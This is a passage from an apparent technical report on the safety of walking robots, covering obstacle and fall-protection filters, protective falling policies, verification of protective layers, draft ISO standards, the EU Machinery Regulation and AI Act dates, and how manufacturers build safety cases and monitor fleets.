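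Shirwatkar and colleagues compared Shield-Loco with a barrier-function filter and a filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Both alternatives treated the quadruped as a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns. In simulated clutter, the robot's planned motion led to far fewer collisions with either alternative than with no filter, but the robot touched obstacles more often and strayed further from the intended path than it did with Shield-Loco.

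With Shield-Loco, the simulated robot still touched obstacles for about 30 time steps per episode on average, mostly because a leg hit something while swinging between safe footholds or because the policy took an extra step.

More computation made this worse. In one version of the search, raising the repetitions from three to six lowered the planning steps with a predicted violation from 9.1 to 6.5, but raised the time steps with real contact from 28.6 to 45.8. A developer who judged the filter only by its plans would therefore have chosen the worse setting. The longer search took 0.64 seconds instead of 0.26. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s moves 32 cm in 0.64 seconds, so the plan is out of date by the time it is ready.

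The filter needs the shape and position of every obstacle, and in the simulations this information was perfect. In the hardware tests, a separate computer ran the search and sent footholds by cable to a Unitree Go2. Every run succeeded, but all were on flat ground. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that the method offers no theoretical guarantee of safety. Their measurements support using it around known, stationary objects, but provide much less evidence that it would protect a child running towards the robot.

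### Handing control to a recovery policy

Once a robot has begun to lose its balance and better footholds cannot help, an older approach gives control to a second policy, trained only to steady the robot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used such a policy to let robots learn new gaits on hardware with few falls. A second policy like this can also protect a robot whose walking policy is already trained.

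For a simulated Laikago quadruped, the recovery policy took over when any of these conditions held:

- the trunk was lower than 0.40 m or higher than 0.55 m
- it tilted by more than about 15 degrees
- it moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s
- it rolled faster than about 29 degrees a second

Returning control to the learning policy as soon as the robot leaves this region can make the two policies alternate rapidly. The software therefore used a simplified model of the robot to predict its motion over the next 0.16 seconds, and returned control only if the learning policy would keep the robot out of the region for that long.

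Extending the prediction to 0.32 seconds reduced falls during training from 551 with no prediction to 204 in a task that required narrow foot placement, while the reward fell by only 6 per cent. Tightening the thresholds was less successful. When the limits on sideways speed and rolling were halved, use of the recovery policy more than doubled and the reward fell by more than half. Falls went from 335 to 275, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

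Across four simulated tasks, the method averaged 48.6 per cent fewer falls than the methods it was compared with. A real Unitree A1 fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of training, and only while learning to balance on two legs.

On the real robot, Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned recovery policy with a handwritten model predictive controller, because it worked better there. A handwritten controller is also easier to inspect, and it may fail in different situations from the network it backs up.

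Switching to the recovery controller can disturb the robot. In a pacing gait, where the legs on each side move together, 9.5 per cent of simulated training runs ended in a fall, compared with 2.5 per cent for the narrow gait. The developers attribute the higher rate to the recovery policy using a different gait, which made the robot wobble at each takeover. A tester should trigger the takeover at many points in the stride, including when nothing is wrong. The recovery controller also sometimes failed to save the robot, so another layer of protection has to deal with falls.

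### Choosing where to fall

A recovery controller is designed to prevent falls, so it may take a large step towards a bystander to stay upright. Zhang, Singh and colleagues instead prioritize the person's safety. They define harm as how far any part of the robot enters a protected zone around the person, so a fall outside that zone does not count as unsafe.

In *FAITH*, a network learns to predict the greatest harm that will follow from an action if the robot then does its best to avoid the zone. A second network, the filter, learns to change the policy's action so as to minimise

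(size of the change)² + λ × max(0, predicted harm + margin)

If the original action is safe, the best choice is to leave it unchanged. If it is dangerous but a safe alternative exists, the filter makes roughly the smallest change that brings the second term to zero. If every action leads into the zone, the second term stays positive and a large λ steers the robot towards the least harmful action. No separate program has to decide when to stop trying to balance. But the result depends heavily on λ. In the point-mass test, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its original value reduced the share of safe runs from 100 to 0.01 per cent.

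The developers ran 4,096 simulated trials of a G1 for each controller, first with the robot walking near protected zones and then with a push added at the start.

| Controller | Walking runs that avoided the zone | Pushed runs that avoided the zone | Task score when pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 21.53% | 123 |
| Speed filter that forbids any approach (α = 0) | 99.95% | 84.52% | 116 |
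| Speed filter with α = 1 | 99.71% | 78.56% | 117 |
| *FAITH* | 99.95% | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, *FAITH* was as safe as the strictest speed filter and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered task score, while the speed filter kept 86 per cent. The results with pushes are less clear, because *FAITH* led by less than one percentage point, which chance could easily explain. The task score also fell by almost a third because the robot gave up its balance more readily, and about one push in seven still sent part of the robot into the zone.

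With boxes in place of a person, a real G1 recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a stronger one. This shows that the behaviour is possible on hardware, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues collected no failure statistics from the hardware tests. They also did not measure how hard the robot would hit someone, so a light touch by a hand and a blow from the torso can count as equal harm.

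### Softening a fall that cannot be avoided

Protecting the robot requires it to fall differently. *SafeFall* runs a small recurrent network alongside the walking policy of a G1. The network reads the trunk's tilt and rotation and each joint's angle and speed at 50 Hz, and estimates whether a fall has become unavoidable. If so, a protective policy takes control.

In each simulated fall, the developers labelled the first two-thirds of the time before impact as safe and a short period just before impact as falling. They left the states in between out of the training data because nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall. The length of the period labelled as falling determines how early the alarm comes.

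| Final period labelled as falling | Stable states that raise a false alarm | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

During the warning time, the protective policy turns the robot so that it lands on sturdy parts. The training reward penalises a force on the head or hands 1,000 times as heavily as the same force on a shin. The developers compared this policy with three simpler responses in over 5,000 simulated falls.

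| Response to the fall | Average peak joint torque | Average peak contact force | Contacts with the head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 613 N·m | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a fixed standing pose | 402 N·m | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Let the joints yield against damping | 304 N·m | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Protective policy | 132 N·m | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

*SafeFall* reports that its protective policy reduces contact force by 68 per cent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk, and by 59 per cent compared with damped joints, which are easy to add. On the real robot, peak impulse was 22 per cent lower with the policy than with damped joints. The hardware test confirms a benefit, but not the large reductions in force and torque.

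A robot that has lost power may resist movement much less than one with damped joints. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a completely limp G1 in simulation. In some trials they pushed the robot while it stood or walked, and in others they disabled one of its leg motors.

The limp robot did worst on all three measures: contact force, the energy of the moving body parts, and how hard the joints struck their end stops. Holding a fixed pose caused the mildest end-stop impacts and was slightly better than going limp on the other two. A learned protective fall had the lowest contact force and energy because the robot spread its legs and braced its arms in a triangle. Xu and colleagues also found that going limp, with zero torque, produced the highest accelerations and joint forces.

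In all of these experiments, a controlled fall damaged the robot less than a limp one. It is less clear which of the simpler responses to choose, because that depends on which parts the developer most wants to protect.

None of the experiments measured the effect on bystanders. A fall with less energy may also hurt less if the robot hits someone, but an arm thrown out to protect the robot's head can strike a child. In some of its falls, the *SafeFall* robot turned its upper body through 180 degrees, which people nearby would not expect. Getting the robot back on its feet can also conflict with keeping people safe. Xu and colleagues trained their policy to stand up again promptly, which it did in eight of ten trials on a slippery surface. But a flailing G1 has bloodied a man's nose, and beside a crowd it may be safer for the robot to lie still.

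A developer therefore has to decide whether protecting people or protecting the robot takes priority. Near people, it makes sense to first rule out falls that would hit someone, then choose from the remaining falls the one that best protects the robot's cameras and hands.

### What the protective layer must prove

A protective layer needs its own verification, because it can respond too late, act without cause or fail to act. Standards specify how reliable these protective functions must be, but the assessor first needs measurements of each kind of error.

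#### Detection time

The safety layer must complete its response before harm occurs. Suppose a robot and a person approach each other at 1 m/s each. The laser scan is up to 0.1 seconds old and the software needs 0.3 seconds, so the gap shrinks by up to 0.8 m before the robot starts braking. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another second, in which the robot covers 0.5 m and the person 1 m. The layer must therefore detect the person at least 2.3 m away, plus the reach of the robot's limbs.

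The assessor needs the shortest warning times before falls, grouped by cause, not just the average. If the average is 0.41 seconds, some falls will come with only half that much warning, and a hard push may leave almost none.

#### False alarms

The *SafeFall* predictor checks the robot 180,000 times an hour, so its false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent would mean about 108 false alarms an hour. Many would come in clusters, and ordinary walking should produce fewer than the disturbed motion in the test data. Even so, one false alarm is enough to throw a healthy robot to the ground, possibly onto someone. The predictor raised no false alarms when the developers gently pushed the real robot, but that test was short compared with a working day. Requiring five positive checks in a row would remove many false alarms but shorten the warning by 0.08 seconds.

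#### Missed falls

*SafeFall* gives the false-alarm rate and the warning time but not the share of falls that the predictor misses. A predictor that never raises an alarm has a perfect false-alarm rate, so an assessor needs the miss rate as well. If the predictor detects all of 299 randomly chosen falls, the assessor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of falls of that kind. The result would not cover stairs or ledges, since *SafeFall* works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

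#### Independence

Two layers multiply their protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a policy starts to fall once in 100 hours and the protective layer misses 5 per cent of falls. The robot then has one unprotected fall in 2,000 hours. But if a fifth of the falls begin with a sensor fault that also blinds the protective layer, the layer misses

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

of all falls, and an unprotected fall occurs about once in 417 hours.

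Several of these systems share sensors or data with the policy they protect. The *SafeFall* predictor reads trunk tilt and joint angles, as a blind walking policy does. The adversary that toppled ANYmal did so partly by falsifying the robot's estimate of its orientation. A predictor that relied on the same estimate would probably detect the fall, but later than it should. Similarly, if a box is missing from the obstacle map, neither a planner nor a foothold filter that uses the map will account for it. A second motion sensor, force sensors in the feet or a laser scanner fixed to the building would make such shared failures less likely, especially with a separate computer and power supply.

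Testers can check the protective layer's independence by creating faults. They can freeze a sensor reading, add a false tilt, delete an obstacle from the map or disable a motor, then measure whether the layer still acts in time. They should repeat these tests after retraining the walking policy. *SafeFall* reports that after a switch to a walking controller with a different gait, the protective policy still halved the peak contact force compared with damped joints, but the fall predictor needed retraining.

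## Standards, law and the decision to release

After testing a walking robot and adding protective layers, a manufacturer must decide whether the robot is safe enough to sell. For most machines, a technical standard helps by listing requirements that an independent laboratory can check. No published international standard yet does this for robots that must balance to stay upright. European machinery law will apply to them anyway from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers have to build much of the safety argument themselves.

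### What a manufacturer can certify in December 2026

The standard that best fits walking robots is ISO 25785-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is still drafting. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

According to MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, the period for UK comments on the proposal closed in April 2025. ISO (2025) listed a working draft that June, and by mid-2026 its committee was reviewing a committee draft. National standards bodies must normally vote on a later draft before publication. A manufacturer can design a robot to the committee draft, but the requirements may change, and a certificate based on them would have little authority.

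The standard will also be limited to industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes, shops or stage shows. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, even in a factory. The draft does not cover the hazards of underground use or explosive atmospheres, although quadrupeds already inspect mines and offshore platforms. A planned second part will deal with installing the robots at a particular site.

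ISO 18646-5, which ISO (2026) published in July, describes locomotion tests for legged service robots. Manufacturers can already use it, but only to measure performance, because ISO (2026) states that it is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. It also does not specify which tests a particular type of robot should take, so a buyer comparing two robots should check that both manufacturers ran the same ones. A good result can support a claim about performance, but it does not show how often the robot falls.

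Older safety standards each cover part of the problem. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports an IEEE study group's finding that most robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stays upright without power. The exception was the US standard R15.08-1, which does not exclude legged robots, but its stability tests check only whether a heavy or distant load could tip the robot over.

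| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial sites, and balance that depends on taking steps |
| ISO 26058-1 (working draft) | Other industrial mobile robots | Robots that balance actively |
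| R15.08-1 (US) | Industrial mobile robots | Falls caused by anything except the load |

The proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British standards body BSI, identifies the gaps in the first three standards. ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise overturning and falling, but refers to wheelchair tests for stability. ISO (2024) circulated a revised draft for service robots, but had still not published it in spring 2026. The scope of the ISO 26058-1 working draft leaves robots that balance actively to ISO 25785-1.

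### Why the usual reliability ratings do not fit

Machinery standards rate a protective function by how often it fails dangerously. ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e, and ISO 10218 requires level d for the most critical protective functions of industrial robots. Level d corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. Engineers usually calculate such rates from component data, because demonstrating even the upper limit with walking tests would take about three million hours without a fall, or 342 years for one robot.

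The calculation works for a sensor and a switch that stop a fixed arm. But a policy can make a robot fall while every component is working, for example by responding badly to a sudden stop. Prather and Keller argue that such hazards depend on what the robot is doing and on its surroundings, so a success rate for the behaviour describes them better than a failure rate per hour. They also found no standard test methods for validating a protective function that relies on balance.

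ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, has been proposed as a better model. It covers functional insufficiencies, which can cause hazards even when nothing has broken. A walking robot's policy responding poorly to a sudden stop would be one example. The assessor would look for the conditions that trigger the poor response, then change the robot or exclude those conditions from its operating domain.

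The study group also recommends classifying all robots by their physical abilities, behaviour and use instead of trying to define "humanoid". On one example scale, any robot that steps or jumps belongs to level 3, so two-legged and four-legged robots could take the same stability tests. The group proposes that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. This division makes sense if the bodies coordinate, because a threshold such as a maximum fall rate is useless without an agreed way to measure it.

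Research offers limited help in the meantime. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

### China's plan for humanoid standards

China's plan for a national system of humanoid robot standards was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The industry ministry opened the draft for comment from 25 August to 23 September, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The plan's targets are at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them.

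The proposed standards cover capability tests, application scenarios and safety governance, among other subjects. For industrial sites, the draft calls for requirements on what humanoids can do and how well they adapt to their surroundings. It also proposes common methods for grading robots' capabilities and a unique identifier for each robot. The identifier could help investigators link an accident to the robot's software history, which was hard to establish after the kick in Urumqi.

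The draft sets out which standards to write, so a manufacturer cannot certify a robot against it. China may also deploy many humanoids before the standards are ready. In June 2026 the ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies launched an initiative that aims, by the end of the year, to have humanoids in regular use in representative settings and to have the capacity to deploy 10,000 units.

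### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess its risks, meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, and prepare technical documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Machines made for temporary research use in laboratories or for military or police purposes are exempt.

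A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard the EU has officially listed for this purpose) can presume that its robot meets the requirements the standard covers. Work on a European version of ISO 25785-1 began in January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Until there is a harmonised standard for balance, the manufacturer has to justify its own solution to each balance-related requirement.

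Annex III requires a machine to be stable enough to avoid falling during any action, which no legged robot can guarantee. Under its general principles, however, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its robot falls as rarely as current methods allow, but it would have to compare those methods, not just report its own fall rate.

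The emergency-stop rule is more flexible. It allows the stop to trigger protective movements and forbids it from creating additional risks, so a controlled sit-down could satisfy the rule better than cutting the power.

Authorities may also ask for source code or programming logic if they need it to check a robot. The European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. The program that runs a learned policy fits this definition, but the network's weights do not. An authority could therefore read all the code and still need tests to judge how the robot walks.

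### Does a frozen policy count as "self-evolving"?

Most walking policies have weights that do not change in service after training. Whether they still count as self-evolving under the Regulation can determine who has to assess the robot. Walking robots are not a listed high-risk category, so by default the manufacturer may assess them itself. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent assessment is compulsory for six categories, two of which involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

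One of these categories covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the independent assessment applies only to that system, not the whole robot. Both categories apply only to components or systems that have a safety function and self-evolving behaviour.

A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A policy that only makes the robot walk probably has no safety function if a fence keeps everyone out of reach, but it probably has one if the manufacturer relies on it to avoid falling on people. Adding a filter that limits speed near people does not clearly remove the policy from the safety function, because the policy still has to make the robot brake without falling.

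The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", but other provisions suggest that it means change after sale. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life. It also prohibits dangerous changes to settings or rules during a machine's "learning phase". A frozen policy has finished learning before the customer receives it. The two categories also already mention machine learning, so "self-evolving" would be redundant if it covered every trained network.

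The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) takes a broader view, arguing that the rules probably cover reinforcement learning even when the policy is frozen, because the network evolved during training and shows the results in operation. Intertek acknowledges that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition. Because it sells certification, it also has an interest in a broad interpretation.

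One reason for placing a category on the compulsory list is uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and that uncertainty exists whether or not a policy keeps learning. The purpose of the rules therefore gives some support to the view that the list covers frozen policies. On balance, the wording favours excluding them, but the question is not settled. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reports that the European Commission has released draft chapters of its guide to the Regulation, which may still change.

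If a manufacturer assesses its own robot and an authority later adopts the broader interpretation, the robot will have been on sale without a compulsory assessment, which could be expensive for the manufacturer. A manufacturer whose policy protects people should therefore consult a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out these assessments, before finishing the design. It should also plan for the extra rules on self-evolving systems. Under these rules, the robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and the manufacturer must enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep each record for a year.

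### The AI Act's dates for machinery

The full high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will no longer apply directly to machinery. The EU made this change in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What changes for walking robots |
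|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2028 | The added AI requirements must apply by this date |

The Omnibus also sets a date of 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German occupational-safety body KAN, this date applies to AI classified as high-risk by its use, not to AI built into products.

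Under the amendments reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the future requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and monitoring after sale. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer may rely on those adopted under the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, stresses that the existing safety requirements apply in the meantime. A manufacturer therefore cannot wait until August 2028 to assess a learned policy.

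A manufacturer cannot avoid the AI requirements simply by describing the policy as a convenience feature. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that AI used only for efficiency or ease of use generally does not count as a safety component, but that it may if its failure endangers people. If a humanoid's walking policy fails, the robot can fall on anyone within reach.

### A safety case for one claim

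Since no standard settles whether a walking robot is safe enough, the manufacturer needs a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that a humanoid does not fall on level floors at speeds up to 1 m/s with people nearby. Testing cannot show that the robot never falls, so the manufacturer first has to decide what rate of falls is acceptable.

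A fall rate that seems low for one robot may be unacceptable for a fleet. As an illustration, 100 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year work 200,000 hours in total. If each falls once per 1,000 hours, the fleet has 200 falls a year. If someone is within reach in 5 per cent of them, ten falls a year could hit a person. Reducing this to one a year requires a fall rate of one per 10,000 hours.

A testable version of the claim would be that, on dry, level floors of the listed materials, at up to 1 m/s and without a load, the robot falls at most once per 10,000 hours, and someone is within reach in at most 5 per cent of those falls. The safety case can divide this into smaller claims.

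| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The stated conditions match the site | Floor measurements and records of how people move | Spills, dropped objects and unusual behaviour |
| The policy falls no more often than claimed | Random and adversarial tests, simulation matched to hardware, and fall-free hours | Rare falls and errors in the simulator |
| The robot keeps people out of falling range | Detection and braking tests on the slipperiest permitted floor | People who approach quickly or from a blind spot |
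| The protective layer reduces harm when a fall begins | Missed-fall rate, warning times and contact forces | Little evidence about injuries to bystanders |
| The robot runs the software that was tested | Version records and checks at start-up | Wear, repairs and faulty sensors |

The sub-claims about falling and keeping a distance need to be tested together as well as separately. Cassie's recurrent policy fell when its commanded speed alternated at certain frequencies, so a speed filter meant to make falls harmless could cause one by repeatedly slowing the robot and letting it speed up again. Testers should run the policy and filter together while dummies approach, stop and retreat at different points in the robot's stride.

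The 5 per cent figure also needs evidence from actual or provoked falls. Someone may be within reach for 5 per cent of the working day but during 20 per cent of falls, because people bump into the robot or make it stop suddenly. At the same fall rate, the fleet would have four dangerous falls a year instead of one.

For the policy itself, the manufacturer can adapt AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases about machine learning. It links the system's safety requirements to requirements for the learned component, then requires evidence about the data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed data set. A walking policy generates its data in a simulator, so the manufacturer should document the simulator's physics, the ranges of domain randomisation, the reward and the conditions that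 end a training episode. If the hips cannot collide in the simulator, for instance, the manufacturer has to explain in the safety case what prevents a collision on the robot.

The manufacturer needs about 30,000 hours without a fall, or 300 hours from each of the 100 robots, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the average fall rate is at most one per 10,000 hours. With one fall in that time, it could claim only a rate of at most about one per 6,300 hours.

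The manufacturer should not collect those hours around people whose safety depends on the claim, so it makes more sense to release the robot first at sites where a fence keeps people out of falling range. Hours at those sites can support the claim about the policy on similar floors, but they provide no evidence about how safe the robot is near people. The manufacturer would still need the tests with dummies and measurements of the protective layer before removing the fence.

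### Who signs the release

The manufacturer signs the EU declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the robot. If the law requires a notified body to assess the robot, that body must be independent of the design, but the manufacturer remains responsible even after the body approves the robot. If the manufacturer assesses its own robot, no outsider has to examine the safety case before sale.

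The company should therefore create some independence itself by giving the authority to approve or refuse the release to someone outside the team that trained the policy. It should also set the acceptance limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team under pressure to ship could loosen the limits after the robot falls in a test.

The release record should identify the exact policy weights, motor firmware, safety filter and hardware, along with the permitted floors, speeds and loads. It should list the gaps in the evidence and explain why the company accepted them. A gap such as "no evidence on wet floors" needs a safeguard, for example an instruction to stop the robot after a spill and a way to check that operators follow it.

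### Monitoring robots in service

Monitoring falls alone reveals problems slowly, so the manufacturer should also monitor large trunk tilts, recovery steps, filter interventions and activations of the protective layer. A rise in recovery steps after a change of flooring could reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. The records need to include working hours, so that a fall rate can be calculated, as well as software versions and site conditions.

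The company can decide in advance what evidence would contradict its claim. Its 100 robots together work about 16,700 hours a month, so a rate of one fall per 10,000 hours would produce about 1.7 falls a month. If the claim holds and falls are independent, five or more would occur in only about 3 per cent of months. Five falls in a month would therefore be a sensible trigger for restricting the robots while engineers investigate. A single fall onto a person should trigger an investigation immediately.

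The European Union's rules also set some duties after sale. The robot must be able to identify its installed safety software and collect evidence of changes to it. The log of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload, and the manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after sale. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a robot does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the robot. If the robot also presents a risk to people, the manufacturer must inform the authorities immediately.

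### What to test again after an update

An update can invalidate evidence even when it improves average performance. The manufacturer should identify which parts of the safety case depend on the changed component, then repeat the tests that support them.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained walking policy | Random tests, searches with a new adversary, hardware trials, braking, and fall prediction | Site measurements and tests of a separate person sensor |
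| Motor firmware or joint gains | Gap between simulation and hardware, braking, recovery, and random hardware trials | Site measurements and person detection |
| Speed filter or person sensor | Detection time, missed people, false alarms, and sudden stops with the policy running | Tests of the policy under commands it still receives |
| New feet, battery or payload | Simulator gap, grip, peak power, braking and falls | Software checks and tests of a separate person sensor |
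| New site | Floor and people surveys, plus tests of any new condition | Results for conditions the sites share |

A firmware update can change how a robot responds to motor commands even when the policy's weights stay the same. If the update delays those commands by ten milliseconds, the policy controls a slightly different robot from the one in its tests. The manufacturer should compare the robot's response before and after the update, then run a new random sample of walking trials.

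Running a new policy on recorded sensor data can reveal large differences from the old one, but it cannot show whether the new policy walks safely, because the first action that differs from the old policy's would change the robot's posture and all later sensor readings. The manufacturer therefore has to let the new policy control a simulated robot, then a real one in a fenced area, before sending it to customers. The manufacturer should also keep the old policy and check that it works with the current firmware, so that the update can be reversed.

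Legal responsibility can shift when someone other than the manufacturer modifies the robot. Suppose a warehouse company retrains the policy in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and the robot then needs additional measures to keep it stable. The retraining could count as a substantial modification, in which case the warehouse company would take on the manufacturer's legal obligations for the modified robot. An update the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, but the manufacturer must still keep the robot compliant and the declaration up to date.

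Frequent retraining also makes a low fall rate harder to demonstrate. The fleet needs almost two months to collect 30,000 hours, so a manufacturer that replaces the policy every month will never complete the trial for any one version. The manufacturer could group several improvements into one release, or limit each new policy to fenced sites until it has enough hours of its own.
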